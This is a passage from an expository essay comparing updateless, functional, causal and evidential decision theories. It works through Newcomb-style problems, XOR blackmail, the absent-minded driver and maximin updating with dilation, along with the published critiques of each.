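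Adding $1,001,000 to every outcome turns the story into the open-box problem without changing what any of these theories recommends. An agent then has $1,000,000 after arriving and paying, $1,001,000 after arriving and refusing, and $1,000 after staying in the desert. The policies of paying and refusing are worth $990,010 and $11,000, as before.

Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that people respond to the framing, which emphasizes money left on a table in one story and a death in the other. Refusing to pay the driver also means cheating someone who saved your life. They infer that intuition is a poor guide to either case, and that one should take one box and pay the driver. But someone could accept that the dollar figures are equivalent and still think that gratitude is the only good reason to pay, in which case the driver story does not support leaving the thousand dollars in box A.

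### Where UDT and EDT disagree

UDT can look like EDT with the updating left out. Both take one closed box, and an EDT agent that opens its eyes loses what it would have won with them shut. XOR blackmail is a problem in which the EDT agent loses money to a predictor that a UDT agent would send away. ("XOR" is the logician's "exclusive or", meaning one or the other but not both.)

In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, an agent has heard a rumour that its house has termites, which would cost it $1,000,000. An honest and infallible predictor finds out whether the rumour is true and predicts whether the agent would pay her $1,000 on receiving a certain letter. She sends the letter if there are no termites and the agent would pay, or if there are termites and it would not. Otherwise she sends nothing. The letter explains all this and asks for the money.

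With the letter in hand, an EDT agent reasons that if it pays there are no termites, and it loses $1,000, whereas if it refuses there are termites, and it loses $1,000,000. So it pays. A CDT agent refuses, because paying doesn't get rid of termites. To find the best policy, let t be the prior probability of termites:

- Pay on receiving the letter: expected loss = 1,000,000t + 1,000(1 − t)
- Refuse on receiving the letter: expected loss = 1,000,000t

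Termites are equally likely under either policy, and a policy of paying only adds a bill whenever the house is sound, so a UDT agent refuses. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) gives the original version, in which the sums are more striking and the victim is an AI system that trades stocks. The system assigns a 0.4 per cent probability to a scandal that would cost it $150 million, and the blackmailer asks for $100 million. The expected loss is $0.6 million from refusing and $100.2 million from paying.

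This separates UDT from ordinary EDT, but not from an EDT agent that never updates. Before the letter comes, termites have no connection with the agent's policy, so an EDT agent that chose a policy by its prior would also refuse. UDT and updateless EDT choose differently when the prior already contains a correlation and nothing in the world models the agent. In the smoking lesion problem, a lesion makes people love smoking and gives 99 per cent of those who have it a fatal cancer, against 1 per cent of everyone else. Smoking itself is harmless and worth $1,000, and escaping the cancer is worth $1,000,000. If exactly those with the lesion smoke, EDT's figures are the same as in the closed-box problem, $990,000 for abstaining and $11,000 for smoking. The agent has observed nothing, so an EDT agent that never updates would also abstain. But the lesion doesn't run the agent's program or predict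 its output, so by Dai's algorithm a UDT agent should smoke.

Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate the difference between Newcomb's problem and the smoking problem with two contracts. Before the prediction, a CDT agent would sign a contract to take one box, but it would turn down a contract not to smoke. They think the smoking problem is badly confused and that philosophers should drop it. In a population of EDT agents, nobody would smoke, and the correlation the agents rely on would disappear.

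### Timeless and functional decision theory

Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory (TDT) is the older of UDT's two close relatives. Dai wrote *Towards a New Decision Theory* partly because he saw little hope that Yudkowsky would publish TDT soon. *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* summarizes TDT as choosing as though one controlled the logical output of an abstract computation. Two working calculators on opposite sides of the world both give 7,336 for 6,288 + 1,048, although neither influences the other. Similarly, a copy or good model of an agent will reach the same conclusion as the agent. UDT also treats a choice as the output of an algorithm.

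The original form of TDT still updates, however. According to Arbital's *Updateless decision theories*, an updating TDT can be fairly judged only on problems where the payoff depends solely on what the agent does given the input it actually received. Updateless theories can also be fairly judged on problems, such as counterfactual mugging, where the payoff depends on what the agent would do given some other input.

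Functional decision theory (FDT) is Yudkowsky and Soares's own proposal. They compare it with the standard theories by writing all three as rules for maximizing an expectation. With A for the action, X for the observation and F for the agent's decision function, the rules are:

EDT: choose a to maximize E[ U | X = x, A = a ]

CDT: choose a to maximize E[ U | X = x, do(A = a) ]

FDT: choose a to maximize E[ U | do(F(x) = a) ]

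The operator "do" sets a variable to a value and recalculates only the things that depend on that variable. In CDT the variable is the physical act, which doesn't affect the prediction, whereas in FDT it is the output of a function, which the prediction depends on. A CDT agent also conditions on the observation x, while an FDT agent uses x only to identify which output it is choosing, much as Dai's program uses its input. An FDT agent who sees a full box B still takes it alone, because when it imagines taking both boxes, it imagines a world in which it would probably have seen an empty box B.

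As written, the FDT rule picks an action for the current observation, as Dai's original UDT1 does. Yudkowsky and Soares mention in a footnote that they prefer a version that picks a whole policy, and that the difference matters only in certain problems with several agents. Dai's problem, in which two numbered copies of an agent must choose differently, seems to be one of these. In other problems, FDT and UDT give the same answers.

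| Problem | CDT | EDT | FDT | UDT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb, closed boxes | Both boxes | B alone | B alone | B alone |
| Newcomb, box B visibly full | Both boxes | Both boxes | B alone | B alone |
| Parfit's hitchhiker, in the city | Refuse | Refuse | Pay | Pay |
| XOR blackmail, letter received | Refuse | Pay | Refuse | Refuse |
| Smoking lesion | Smoke | Abstain | Smoke | Smoke |
| Counterfactual mugging, after tails | Refuse | Refuse | Pay | Pay |

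The EDT column shows the textbook version of the theory. Some defenders of EDT argue that an agent that knows its own inclinations learns nothing more from its choice. On that view, an EDT agent smokes and also takes both closed boxes. But EDT agents still pay in the blackmail letter problem, even with perfect self-knowledge.

### Does winning show rationality?

Yudkowsky and Soares rest their case mainly on results. FDT agents find full boxes in Newcomb's problem and get a ride out of the desert in Parfit's hitchhiker. They say it would be odd to hide the correct theory of rationality from a beloved daughter in case she believed it and did worse. Defenders of CDT usually reply that Newcomb's predictor rewards irrationality. Someone can always devise a test that a bad theory passes, and Yudkowsky and Soares themselves describe one in which a predictor enriches exactly those agents who pick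 whichever action comes first in the alphabet. They answer that Newcomb's predictor responds only to what an agent decides, not to how it decides. They call a problem fair if the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on its behaviour in that problem, and they claim that FDT does at least as well as its rivals in all fair problems they have been able to construct.

In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz (2018) doubts that anyone can state this standard without taking sides. He had refereed the paper for a philosophy journal and recommended major revisions, and he published his report after the editors rejected the paper. He argues that a causal theorist will call Newcomb's problem unfair because the outcome also depends on what is already in the box, which the agent can't control. Yudkowsky and Soares also admit that the definition has problems. If someone punishes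 everyone who acts as a copy of a particular FDT agent would, that agent must lose, even though the punishment depends only on behaviour.

Schwarz grants that purely selfish FDT agents often do better on average across a population. He prefers to compare theories by how well their followers do in the same situation, regardless of how they got there. Suppose a thousand UDT agents and a thousand CDT agents each face the open boxes. About 990 of the UDT agents find box B full and leave with $1,000,000. About ten of the CDT agents find it full and leave with $1,001,000, so they did better by Schwarz's test. He says that CDT agents also do better when box B is empty, but that depends on the predictor's rule. Under the rule in Yudkowsky and Soares's version, a UDT agent takes both boxes when B is empty and does just as well. Schwarz doesn't claim he can prove that his test is the right one.

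In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019), the philosopher William MacAskill objects that "getting the most utility" is vague, since it can refer to utility over an agent's lifetime, average utility over repeated problems or utility in worlds that the agent isn't in. This objection has less force against UDT. Demski, replying below the critique, says that the claim for UDT is definite, namely that its policy has the highest expected utility by its own prior, and that this makes sense for any one-player game with a specified tree of moves. MacAskill responds with the example of someone whose prior favoured avocado sandwiches, but who has since tasted both fillings and found that she prefers hummus. Surely, he argues, she shouldn't go by her prior. She would also choose hummus under UDT, because the policy of eating whichever filling she turns out to like is better by her prior than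 the policy of eating avocado regardless, just as the walker's best policy was to follow the forecast.

Demski's definition removes the vagueness, but the dispute is over whether to judge by the prior, as it was in the mugging. Demski's reason for doing so is that CDT and EDT agents would often choose something like FDT if they could choose how to decide in later problems, whereas an FDT agent would keep FDT. MacAskill, like the defender of CDT in the mugging, distinguishes the best procedure from the right act and thinks that CDT can evaluate both. The best procedure also depends on the world, since it would be better to follow another theory in a world where followers of FDT were burned at the stake.

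Schwarz similarly suggests that an agent's builder could change its preferences instead of its decision theory, for example by giving it enough pride to prefer ruin to giving in to blackmail. A CDT agent with that preference refuses to pay, and blackmailers leave it alone. It would still take both of Newcomb's boxes, but Schwarz thinks that such situations practically never arise. One commenter on his review objected that this approach abandons the distinction between an agent's goals and its strategy for reaching them.

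### Acting on the policy when it has failed

Other objections concern agents who follow the policy and are unlucky. Schwarz imagines someone who can avoid ruin by paying a blackmailer $1 and will never face another blackmailer. The blackmailer is extremely good, though not perfect, at picking victims who will pay. An FDT agent may refuse because people who refuse seldom receive such demands. Schwarz calls this insane, since the demand has already arrived.

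Whether an FDT or UDT agent refuses depends on the demand c, the cost of ruin L, and the probability e that the blackmailer mistakenly threatens someone who would refuse. If she always threatens those who would pay, then paying costs c and refusing costs eL on average, so refusing is better when e is below c/L. If the demand is $1 and ruin costs $1,000,000, refusing is better only if she makes this mistake less than once in a million times. A commenter made the same point against Schwarz, who agreed but replied that some such blackmailer is possible, which is enough for his example.

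In MacAskill's harsher example, the last person in the universe chooses between two open boxes. Taking Left sets off a bomb that will burn the agent slowly to death, and taking Right costs $100. A long-dead predictor simulated the agent and put the bomb in Left if and only if she predicted that the agent would take Right. She left a note that she had predicted Right. Her error rate is one in a trillion trillion. FDT agents take Left. MacAskill thinks this breaks a rule that any decision theory should follow, which is that an agent who is certain of each action's outcome should take the action with the best one.

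If D is the dollar equivalent of burning to death, a policy of taking Left on seeing the bomb has an expected cost of D/10²⁴, and a policy of taking Right costs about $100. Left is the better policy unless D exceeds $10²⁶. Demski compares the agent who meets the bomb to a gambler who loses a bet with odds of a trillion trillion to one in his favour and complains that the bet was irrational. The comparison is fair as a judgment of the policy, but the agent, unlike the gambler, still has a decision to make and can take Right.

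Another commenter noticed that the story doesn't specify what the simulated agent saw. If it saw an empty Left box, then an agent who sees a bomb knows that the predictor has made her rare mistake. Its response to a bomb had no effect on what she did, so a UDT agent will take Right. If the simulated agent saw a bomb too, then the agent can't be sure that it isn't the simulation. A selfish agent would still take Right, because its choice affects its own welfare only if it is the real person. But UDT doesn't allow such indexical values, so a UDT agent counts its copies' interests as its own. The commenter thought this a real problem for UDT as a theory for humans, but a smaller one for artificial agents, because their designers don't have to make them selfish. Someone replied that even a selfish person would want to commit to Left before looking. The commenter conceded this, but had no answer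 to a person who says that they made no such commitment. This seems to count more directly against UDT than any other objection based on a particular case.

Schwarz's last example concerns a man deciding whether to have children, which he knows would make him miserable. He has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT's output had been "no", the man would probably not exist, and he would rather be miserable than not exist. Under FDT he should therefore have children, and he ends up worse off than a follower of CDT. Some commenters objected that the father's choice can't have been the same, because his own existence didn't depend on it. Schwarz answered that the son only needs reason to believe it was the same. UDT may be less vulnerable to this example than FDT, because father and son have different memories and therefore different inputs, and a policy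 can assign them different actions.

### When two things run the same algorithm

The remaining objection is to the idea that FDT, TDT and UDT share. MacAskill describes a foreign calculator that is identical to an ordinary one except that it shows a minus sign exactly when the ordinary one doesn't. The two machines run different algorithms if the sign has its usual meaning on both, but the same algorithm if foreigners use it to mark positive numbers and leave negative numbers unmarked. Nothing inside either machine determines which reading is correct. So whether a predictor ran the agent's algorithm, and therefore whether an FDT agent should take one box, may depend on an arbitrary choice of interpretation.

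A predictor can also beat chance without simulating the agent. If Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take two, it can ask where the agent comes from. An EDT agent would still take only box B, as long as its choice was still evidence of its nationality. An FDT or UDT agent would take both boxes, because its policy has no influence on where it was born. MacAskill counts this against FDT, because he thinks the appeal of one-boxing doesn't depend on the predictor's method. Demski is less sure that one should take one box against such a crude predictor.

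Schwarz objects that if the agent's decision function in fact returns "box B alone", then supposing that it returns "both" is supposing a mathematical falsehood, from which anything follows. One could derive that box B would then be empty, and equally that it would be full. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that they have no satisfactory account of such suppositions, though they regard the gap as technical. Kocurek, in *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents*, offers a partial solution, although he favours CDT. The agent can suppose that its algorithm, whichever one that is, returns "both". This is an ordinary possibility, because the agent might have run a different algorithm, and most people don't know which one they run. The problem remains for an agent that is certain which function it computes, as a program with access to its own source code might be.

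Dai's agent is such a program, and the "mathematical intuition" that he left unspecified is supposed to handle these suppositions. The objection therefore applies fully to UDT whenever an agent must work out what depends on its output. Demski thinks the difficulty would be damning if another approach could avoid it, but he doubts that any can, because a CDT agent in a world governed by mathematical laws must also imagine those laws yielding an action that they don't yield. An agent doesn't need a general answer in the problems with the boxes, the desert and the termites, because the description of each problem includes how the prediction varies with the policy.

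## The absent-minded driver: a policy for situations that look alike

A policy can beat a choice made on the spot even when nobody predicts the agent. The standard example comes from Piccione and Rubinstein's *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (1997). A man sits in a bar, planning his drive home along a highway with two exits. The first exit leads to a disastrous area, for a payoff of 0, and the second leads home, for a payoff of 4. If he passes both, he ends up at a motel, for a payoff of 1. The two intersections look the same, and the driver knows he is too absent-minded to remember whether he has already passed one, so he can't tell which one he has reached.

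Such an agent has imperfect recall, which means that at some point it lacks information it held earlier. A driver with a good memory would pass the first exit, take the second and get 4. Dai's two numbered copies could likewise act differently from each other because each knew its number. The absent-minded driver can observe only that he is at an intersection, so his policy must treat both intersections alike.

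### The plan made in the bar

If the driver always exits he gets 0, and if he always continues he gets 1. He can do better by randomizing. Let p be the probability that he continues, decided afresh at each intersection. The value of the policy is

V(p) = (1 − p) · 0 + p(1 − p) · 4 + p² · 1 = 4p − 3p²

The slope of V is 4 − 6p, which is zero at p = 2/3. The best plan is therefore to continue with probability 2/3, which is worth 4/3. Even tossing a fair coin at each intersection is worth 1.25.

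Even though the driver has a single prior, the lottery beats both of the actions it mixes. This is because he may run it twice on the same trip, which puts a p² term in his expected payoff. If he tossed one coin in the bar and stuck to the result, his expected payoff would be only a weighted average of 0 and 1. Piccione and Rubinstein credit Isbell with showing in 1957 that randomizing at the moment of action can be strictly better than every fixed plan only when an agent may pass through indistinguishable situations on a single path.

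A UDT agent finds the rule with the highest V and follows it at every intersection, without considering which one it has reached. In Dai's terms, the world program calls the agent's program at the first intersection and, if the agent continues, calls it again at the second. The input is the same both times, apart from a random string that serves as the coin.

### Second thoughts at the intersection

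An agent that does ask may change its mind. Suppose first that the driver can't randomize and has planned to continue. On reaching an intersection, he thinks it equally likely to be the first or the second. Exiting then seems worth 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 4 = 2, twice the payoff of his plan. But a driver who exits would have done so at the first intersection, so this must be the first and he should continue.

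Randomizing doesn't remove the conflict. Under the best plan, the driver reaches the first intersection on every trip and the second on two trips out of three. Of all the intersections he ever reaches, a fraction 1/(1 + 2/3) = 3/5 are therefore first ones. Let α be his probability of being at the first. If he now reconsiders p for the rest of the drive, its value appears to be

W(p) = α(4p − 3p²) + (1 − α)(4 − 3p)

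This is highest at p = (7α − 3)/(6α), which is 1/3 when α is 3/5. Continuing with probability 1/3 seems to be worth 1.8, compared with 1.6 for the original plan. Yet a driver who continues with probability 1/3 at every intersection averages V(1/3) = 1 per trip, less than the original plan's average of 4/3.

Unlike the agent in the mugging, who learned how the coin had landed, the driver learns nothing new at the intersection, because he knew in the bar that he would reach one. Piccione and Rubinstein see a conflict between two principles. A person shouldn't revise a plan without new information or new tastes, but should also always maximize expected payoff given current beliefs. They have no doubt that the original plan is the one to commit to, but they are puzzled about how someone at the intersection could justify keeping to it.

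The new plan also changes α, since a driver who exits more often reaches the second intersection less often. If he keeps revising, he settles at p = 4/9, where α is 9/13 and his current p already maximizes W. He could instead recalculate α for each p he considers, which gives an expected payoff of 2V(p)/(1 + p), highest at about p = 0.53. Both values differ from the p he chose in the bar.

| How the driver arrives at p | p | Average payoff per trip |
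|---|---|---|
| Planning in the bar | 2/3 | 1.33 |
| Revising that plan once, with α = 3/5 | 1/3 | 1.00 |
| Revising until p and α agree | 4/9 | 1.19 |
| Recalculating α for each p | 0.53 | 1.28 |

The last method fails because it averages over intersections, while the driver receives one payoff per trip. Continuing more often adds intersections to the average, which can lower it even when the expected payoff per trip rises.

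Someone who refuses to pay Omega because the heads branch never happened can't reject the driver's plan for the same reason. No one predicts what the driver will do, and every payoff comes at the end of the trip he is actually on.

### Changing only the choice at hand

Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997) argue in *The Absent-Minded Driver* that there is no paradox. They think the driver goes wrong when he treats p as something he can reset for the whole road. At each intersection he can determine only what he does there, so he should take his behaviour at the other as given, while knowing that the same reasoning applies at both.

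Suppose, then, that he expects to continue with probability 2/3 at the other intersection, and that α is 3/5. His two actions are worth:

- Exit: 3/5 × 0 + 2/5 × 4 = 8/5
- Continue: 3/5 × (1/3 × 4 + 2/3 × 1) + 2/5 × 1 = 8/5

Neither continuing nor exiting is better, so he has no reason to depart from the plan. For any other p, with α = 1/(1 + p), continuing is better than exiting by (4 − 6p)/(1 + p), where the numerator is the slope of V. A driver who continues too seldom will therefore prefer to continue, and one who continues too often will prefer to exit. The plan p = 2/3 is the only one he has no reason to change. In a companion note, *The Forgetful Passenger* (1997), Aumann, Hart and Perry say that, in general, a decision that is optimal when planning is also optimal when acting.

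Piccione and Rubinstein had included the same calculation in their original paper, but they don't accept that it is the only correct one. In their reply to critics, *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox* (1997), they ask why a driver who changes his mind at one intersection should assume this tells him nothing about what he will do at the next, where the circumstances will be identical. The question resembles the dispute between CDT and EDT. Aumann and his colleagues count only what the present action causes, while under W a change of mind also applies to later behaviour. But W is inconsistent, because the change applies to the second intersection but not to the first, since α keeps the value it had under the old plan. That seems a good reason to reject W, though not to reject every calculation that links the two choices.

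One such calculation does recover the plan. The driver can give each possible trip the probability it had in the bar and divide that probability equally among the intersections on the trip. As Piccione and Rubinstein report, Grove and Halpern observed that his expected payoff at an intersection then equals his expected payoff in the bar, so if he varies the whole policy he will choose p = 2/3. But if he varies only his present action, the same beliefs lead him to abandon the plan. They put α at 2/3 under the best plan, which makes continuing worth 5/3 and exiting 4/3. Whether choosing on the spot agrees with the plan therefore depends on the combination of how he chooses and how he assigns probabilities.

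The reply by Aumann and his colleagues also assumes that the driver can randomize. If he can't, no choice is stable, because a driver who expects to continue at the other intersection prefers to exit, and one who expects to exit there prefers to continue. Piccione and Rubinstein think the paradox is strongest in this version and see no reason to assume that a rational agent can always randomize. UDT still gives an answer, which is to continue every time and get 1.

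Itzhak Gilboa, one of the two economists behind the maximin axioms, restates the problem so that the conflict can't arise. His paper *A Comment on the Absent-Minded Driver Paradox* (1997) argues that no two decision points on the same path should count as the same situation. It replaces the driver with two agents, either of whom may be the first to act, and each takes the other's behaviour as given. In the only symmetric equilibrium of their game, both agents follow the best plan. But in another equilibrium, one agent always exits and the other always continues. Its average payoff is 2, which no absent-minded driver can achieve, so Piccione and Rubinstein doubt that the game describes the driver's situation.

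They offer a further test in which a program computes the driver's choice at each intersection. The driver then decides whether to carry out that choice or replace the program with one that continues with some fixed probability from then on. If the program follows the best plan, a driver who assumes that he kept the program at any earlier intersection will sometimes calculate that he should replace it now. The only rule he would never replace is continuing with probability 4/9. A UDT driver would keep the best plan, because his decision to keep or replace the program is itself part of his policy. If he would replace the program now, he would already have done so at the first intersection, and no fixed probability gives an expected payoff above 4/3 from there.

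### Can better beliefs take the place of a policy?

In the driver's case, a causal calculation with the right α agrees with the best plan. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, ask whether suitable self-locating beliefs (beliefs about who or where one is) can always lead a CDT agent to the plan that is best beforehand. Their first example is Newcomb's problem with closed boxes. If the predictor works by simulating the agent, the agent might assign probability one half to being the simulation. Taking only one box gains $1,000,000 if the agent is the simulation, because it causes the predictor to fill box B, and loses $1,000 if the agent is real. The average gain is $499,500, so even a CDT agent takes one box.

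The same reasoning can make a CDT agent pay in the counterfactual mugging. Suppose that on heads Omega simulates an agent who has been told that the coin landed tails. An agent who hears "tails" is then equally likely to be the real one or the simulation. Paying is worth 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950, the same as its value before the toss. The argument works only if the simulated agent cares about the real agent's money.

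In the general setting of Cooper and colleagues, the world contains "dependants", such as copies, predictors or similar people, whose behaviour depends on the agent's policy. A dependence function F gives each dependant's policy for every policy the agent might have. The best plan is the policy with the highest expected utility conditional on the agent adopting it. This is an evidential standard, so unlike UDT it favours taking only one box in Newcomb's problem even if the predictor merely reads the agent's genes.

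Their CDT agent compares its actions at the present point and holds its behaviour everywhere else fixed. A policy is ratifiable if an agent that expects to follow it finds no better action. When all the dependants are exact copies, the more often the agent expects to occupy a position, the more likely it should think it is to be there now. This rule, called generalized thirding, gives the driver his probability of 3/5. The 1997 result already showed that the best plan is ratifiable under this rule.

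Other dependants need more work. Dorothea and her twin Theodora play a prisoner's dilemma, but Theodora takes a drug that erases her memory and must choose on two separate awakenings. If Theodora cooperates both times, Dorothea gets 3 for cooperating and 5 for defecting. Otherwise she gets 0 or 2. Dorothea believes that if she cooperates with probability p, Theodora will cooperate on each awakening with probability

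F(p) = 1/6 + 2p² − (4/3)p³

Theodora would behave exactly this way if, on each awakening, she ran three independent simulations of Dorothea and followed the majority with probability 5/6. Dorothea can therefore assign probability 6/7 to being one of the six simulations and 1/7 to being the real Dorothea. Her best plan, cooperating with probability about 0.88, is ratifiable under these beliefs.

Always defecting is also ratifiable, and so is cooperating with probability of about 0.36. Dorothea's expected utility is 2(1 − p) + 3F(p)², so the earlier policy is worth about 2.19, always defecting about 2.08, and cooperating with probability 0.36 about 1.68, which is the lowest value of any policy. The causal test detects only whether a small change in the policy would help, so the best policy passes, but a lower local maximum or even a minimum can pass too. To find the best policy, Dorothea still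 has to compare whole policies, as she would from the start under UDT.

Cooper and colleagues prove that an exact model with simulations exists whenever F is a polynomial that can be written with no negative coefficients. If F is merely continuous, such models can approximate the original problem as closely as desired, and their best plans converge on its best plans. If F is also differentiable, the agent can weight its probability of being each dependant by how strongly that dependant responds to small changes in the agent's policy, without needing to imagine simulations. With these beliefs, the best plan is always ratifiable.

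The method breaks down when F can jump, as when a predictor treats a certainty of taking one box quite differently from a probability of 99.9 per cent. For at least one such problem, the single best plan is not ratifiable under any self-locating beliefs that are "faithful" and not "fanciful". Beliefs are faithful if an agent that may have an exact copy gives some probability to being that copy, and thinks that choosing an action makes the copy more likely to take it. They are fanciful if they give some probability to a position that can't occur under the agent's policy. Both conditions seem hard to give up. Without the first, an agent in front of Newcomb's boxes could be sure that it was only the prediction, and CDT would recommend one box for a very strange reason. The positive results also require the dependants to randomize independently each time they act, and Cooper and colleagues show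 that this assumption can't be dropped either.

The absent-minded driver is also a difficult case for infra-Bayesian theory, although the theory reproduces UDT's answers in many problems with predictors. In 2020 its developers said that they had not yet fitted the problem into their framework, because the framework assumes that an agent knows its history. Its belief functions take as input policies that depend on everything the agent has done and observed, which at the second intersection includes having passed the first. Such a policy could tell the driver to pass one exit and take the next, but he can't follow it because he can't tell the intersections apart.

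## Guessing from a signal of unknown value: when a worst-case reasoner should not update

Grünwald and Halpern describe a guessing problem in which a worst-case reasoner abandons the plan that was best beforehand, even though it forgets nothing, unlike the absent-minded driver, and faces no predictor, unlike the agent in Newcomb's problem. The agent must guess whether a quantity Y is 0 or 1, and it knows that Y = 1 has probability 2/3. Before guessing, it sees a signal X, which is also 0 or 1. It does not know how X and Y are related. They might always agree, always differ, or be independent. The loss is 1 for a wrong guess and 0 for a right one, so the expected loss is the probability of guessing wrong.

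The credal set C therefore contains every joint distribution of X and Y with P(Y = 1) = 2/3. When outcomes are stated as losses, maximin means choosing the policy whose highest expected loss over C is lowest.

| Policy | Highest expected loss, before the signal | Highest expected loss, after either signal |
|---|---|---|
| Always guess 1 | 1/3 | 1 |
| Always guess 0 | 2/3 | 1 |
| Guess whatever X shows | 1 | 1 |
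| Guess the opposite of X | 1 | 1 |
| Toss a fair coin | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Before the signal, the best policy is to guess 1 whatever X is. This policy is wrong one time in three under every distribution in C. No policy can guarantee a lower error rate, because X and Y may be independent, in which case the signal is useless and no guess is better than 1.

Suppose the agent sees X = 0, conditions every distribution in C on it, and then applies maximin. Across these distributions, the conditional probability that Y = 1 ranges from 0, where X = 0 only when Y = 0, to 1, where X = 0 only when Y = 1. If the agent guesses 1 with probability q, its worst-case expected loss is the larger of q and 1 − q, which is lowest at q = 1/2. So it guesses by tossing a fair coin, and its expected loss is 1/2. The same happens if it sees X = 1.

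Before it sees the signal, the agent knows that it will prefer the coin toss after either signal, and that the coin toss is worse than its plan. In the counterfactual mugging, paying was better on heads and worse on tails, but here the coin toss is strictly better after every possible observation and strictly worse beforehand. This is a failure of dynamic consistency in the full sense, and it occurs in an environment that does not depend on the agent's policy.

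The last column of the table shows a worst case for each signal separately, but the two cases can't both be true. Guessing 1 after a signal is certain to fail only if Y is never 1 when that signal appears. If this held for both X = 0 and X = 1, Y would never be 1, but the agent knows that Y is 1 two times in three.

### Dilation

Learning X has made the agent's beliefs about Y less definite. The probability that Y = 1 was exactly 2/3, and now it could be anything from 0 to 1. This widening is called dilation. Grünwald and Halpern repeat an example of Walley's in which someone tosses a fair coin twice and the second toss may depend on the first in any way. Before the first toss, the probability of heads on the second is 1/2. Given the result of the first toss, the probability of heads on the second could be anything, since a hidden mechanism might make the two tosses match or differ.

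Grünwald and Halpern accept that dilation can be quite reasonable. Someone who has seen the first coin land heads, and who knows nothing about the mechanism, does not know the chance of heads on the second coin given heads on the first. Grünwald and Halpern think the problem arises when an agent combines dilation with maximin.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities*, summarizing a set of distributions by its range of probabilities leaves out information, and this matters for dilation. In the guessing problem, the range leaves out a constraint that links the two signals. The probabilities of Y = 1 given X = 0 and given X = 1, weighted by how often each signal occurs, must average to 2/3, so if one is very low, the other must be high. An agent that looks only at the range of probabilities after the signal it has received ignores this constraint.

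Conditioning also does badly here on calibration, a standard that doesn't involve worst cases. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30 per cent of the days for which she announced a 30 per cent chance of rain. Grünwald and Halpern extend the idea to sets of probabilities. On the occasions when an agent reports a certain set, that set should match what its original beliefs imply about those occasions. An agent that conditions in the guessing problem reports "anything from 0 to 1" after either signal, and so on every occasion, but the probability over all occasions is known to be 2/3. An agent that ignores X reports 2/3 every time and is calibrated.

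### Two games against a bookie

Grünwald and Halpern explain the reversal by imagining an adversary, whom they call a bookie, who picks a distribution from C and gains whatever the agent loses. What the agent should do depends on when the bookie picks. In what we can call the early game, the bookie picks before the signal:

1. The bookie chooses a distribution P from C.
2. Nature draws X from P, and both players see it.
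3. The agent chooses an action.
4. Nature draws Y from P, conditional on the value of X.
5. The agent pays its loss to the bookie.

In the late game, nature first produces a value of X and shows it to both players. The bookie then chooses any distribution in C that gives the observed value a positive probability, and the game continues from step 3.

In the early game, it is an equilibrium for the agent to always guess 1 and the bookie to make X and Y independent, because neither can gain by changing strategy alone. If X and Y are independent, the agent can't reduce his loss below 1/3, and if the agent always guesses 1, every distribution gives the bookie the same 1/3. In the late game, the bookie can tailor his choice to the signal. The agent tosses a coin, the bookie chooses a distribution under which Y is equally likely to be 0 or 1 given that signal, and the agent loses 1/2. The agent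 does worse in this game because the bookie has also seen X and gains more from it than the agent does.

Grünwald and Halpern show that these results hold generally for finite problems. By Theorem 3.1, the early game always has an equilibrium, and in any equilibrium the agent's policy is one that maximin recommends before the observation. By Theorem 3.2, the late game also always has an equilibrium, and in any equilibrium the agent's action is one that maximin recommends after conditioning. They conclude that there is no real inconsistency. An agent in the early game should follow its plan both before and after seeing X, and an agent in the late game should intend from the start to toss a coin.

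The timing also determines whether the signal tells the agent anything about the bookie. Adapting another of their examples, suppose that C contains only two distributions and their mixtures. Under P₁, X is 0 with probability 0.9, and Y = 1 has probability 0.9 when X = 0 but 0.1 when X = 1. Under P₂, the two values of X swap roles. An agent that sees X = 0 in the early game has good evidence that the bookie chose P₁, and hence that Y = 1. Guessing 1 whatever the signal has an expected loss of only 0.18. In the late game, X = 0 is no evidence about a choice the bookie hasn't yet made, so the probability of Y = 1 could be anything from 0.1 to 0.9, and the agent should again toss a coin. An agent that conditions each distribution separately reasons as if it were in the late game, ignoring that P₁ made its observation nine times as likely as P₂ did.

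An agent that faces no bookie has to decide which game its situation resembles. If the relation between signal and outcome is fixed but unknown to the agent, the early game seems the better model, because observing the signal doesn't change that relation. The late game fits situations where an opponent can react to the signal after both sides have seen it.

Still, someone who has seen X = 0 might object that the guarantee of 1/3 is an average over both signals. If guessing 1 does badly when X = 0, it makes up for this only when X = 1, which didn't happen. The agent whom Omega asks for $100 after tails has a similar but stronger complaint, because it knows that paying loses it $100. The guesser knows only that guessing 1 might be a mistake.

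### The least favourable prior

The equilibrium of the early game also connects maximin with UDT. Write L(π; P) for the expected loss of policy π under distribution P. Theorem 3.1 implies that there are a policy π* and a distribution P* in C such that

min over π of [ max over P of L(π; P) ] = L(π*; P*) = max over P of [ min over π of L(π; P) ]

The left side is the best guarantee that any policy offers. The right side is the loss of an agent that knows the distribution and responds as well as it can, when the distribution is chosen to make that loss as high as possible. P* is therefore a least favourable prior, the member of C under which the best achievable expected utility is lowest. The maximin policy π* is also a best policy for an agent whose only prior is P*.

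In the guessing problem, P* can be the distribution that makes X and Y independent. An agent with that prior plans to guess 1. After it sees X = 0 and updates in the ordinary way, Y = 1 still has probability 2/3, so it still guesses 1. As in the umbrella example, there is one prior, the environment ignores the policy, and each observation has its own bracket in the sum. Grünwald and Halpern note that one can always view the maximin policy as the result of conditioning a single special distribution instead of the whole set. The reversal comes from choosing the worst distribution again after the observation.

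So the maximin planner does what a UDT agent with the prior P* would do, but so does an ordinary Bayesian with that prior. The guessing problem is a reason not to look for a new worst case after each observation, but it doesn't show that an agent should never update. Fixing the prior doesn't help in the mugging, because Nesov's agent has a single prior from the start and still refuses once it updates. This evidence suggests that the conflict caused by predictors and the one caused by sets of beliefs need different solutions.

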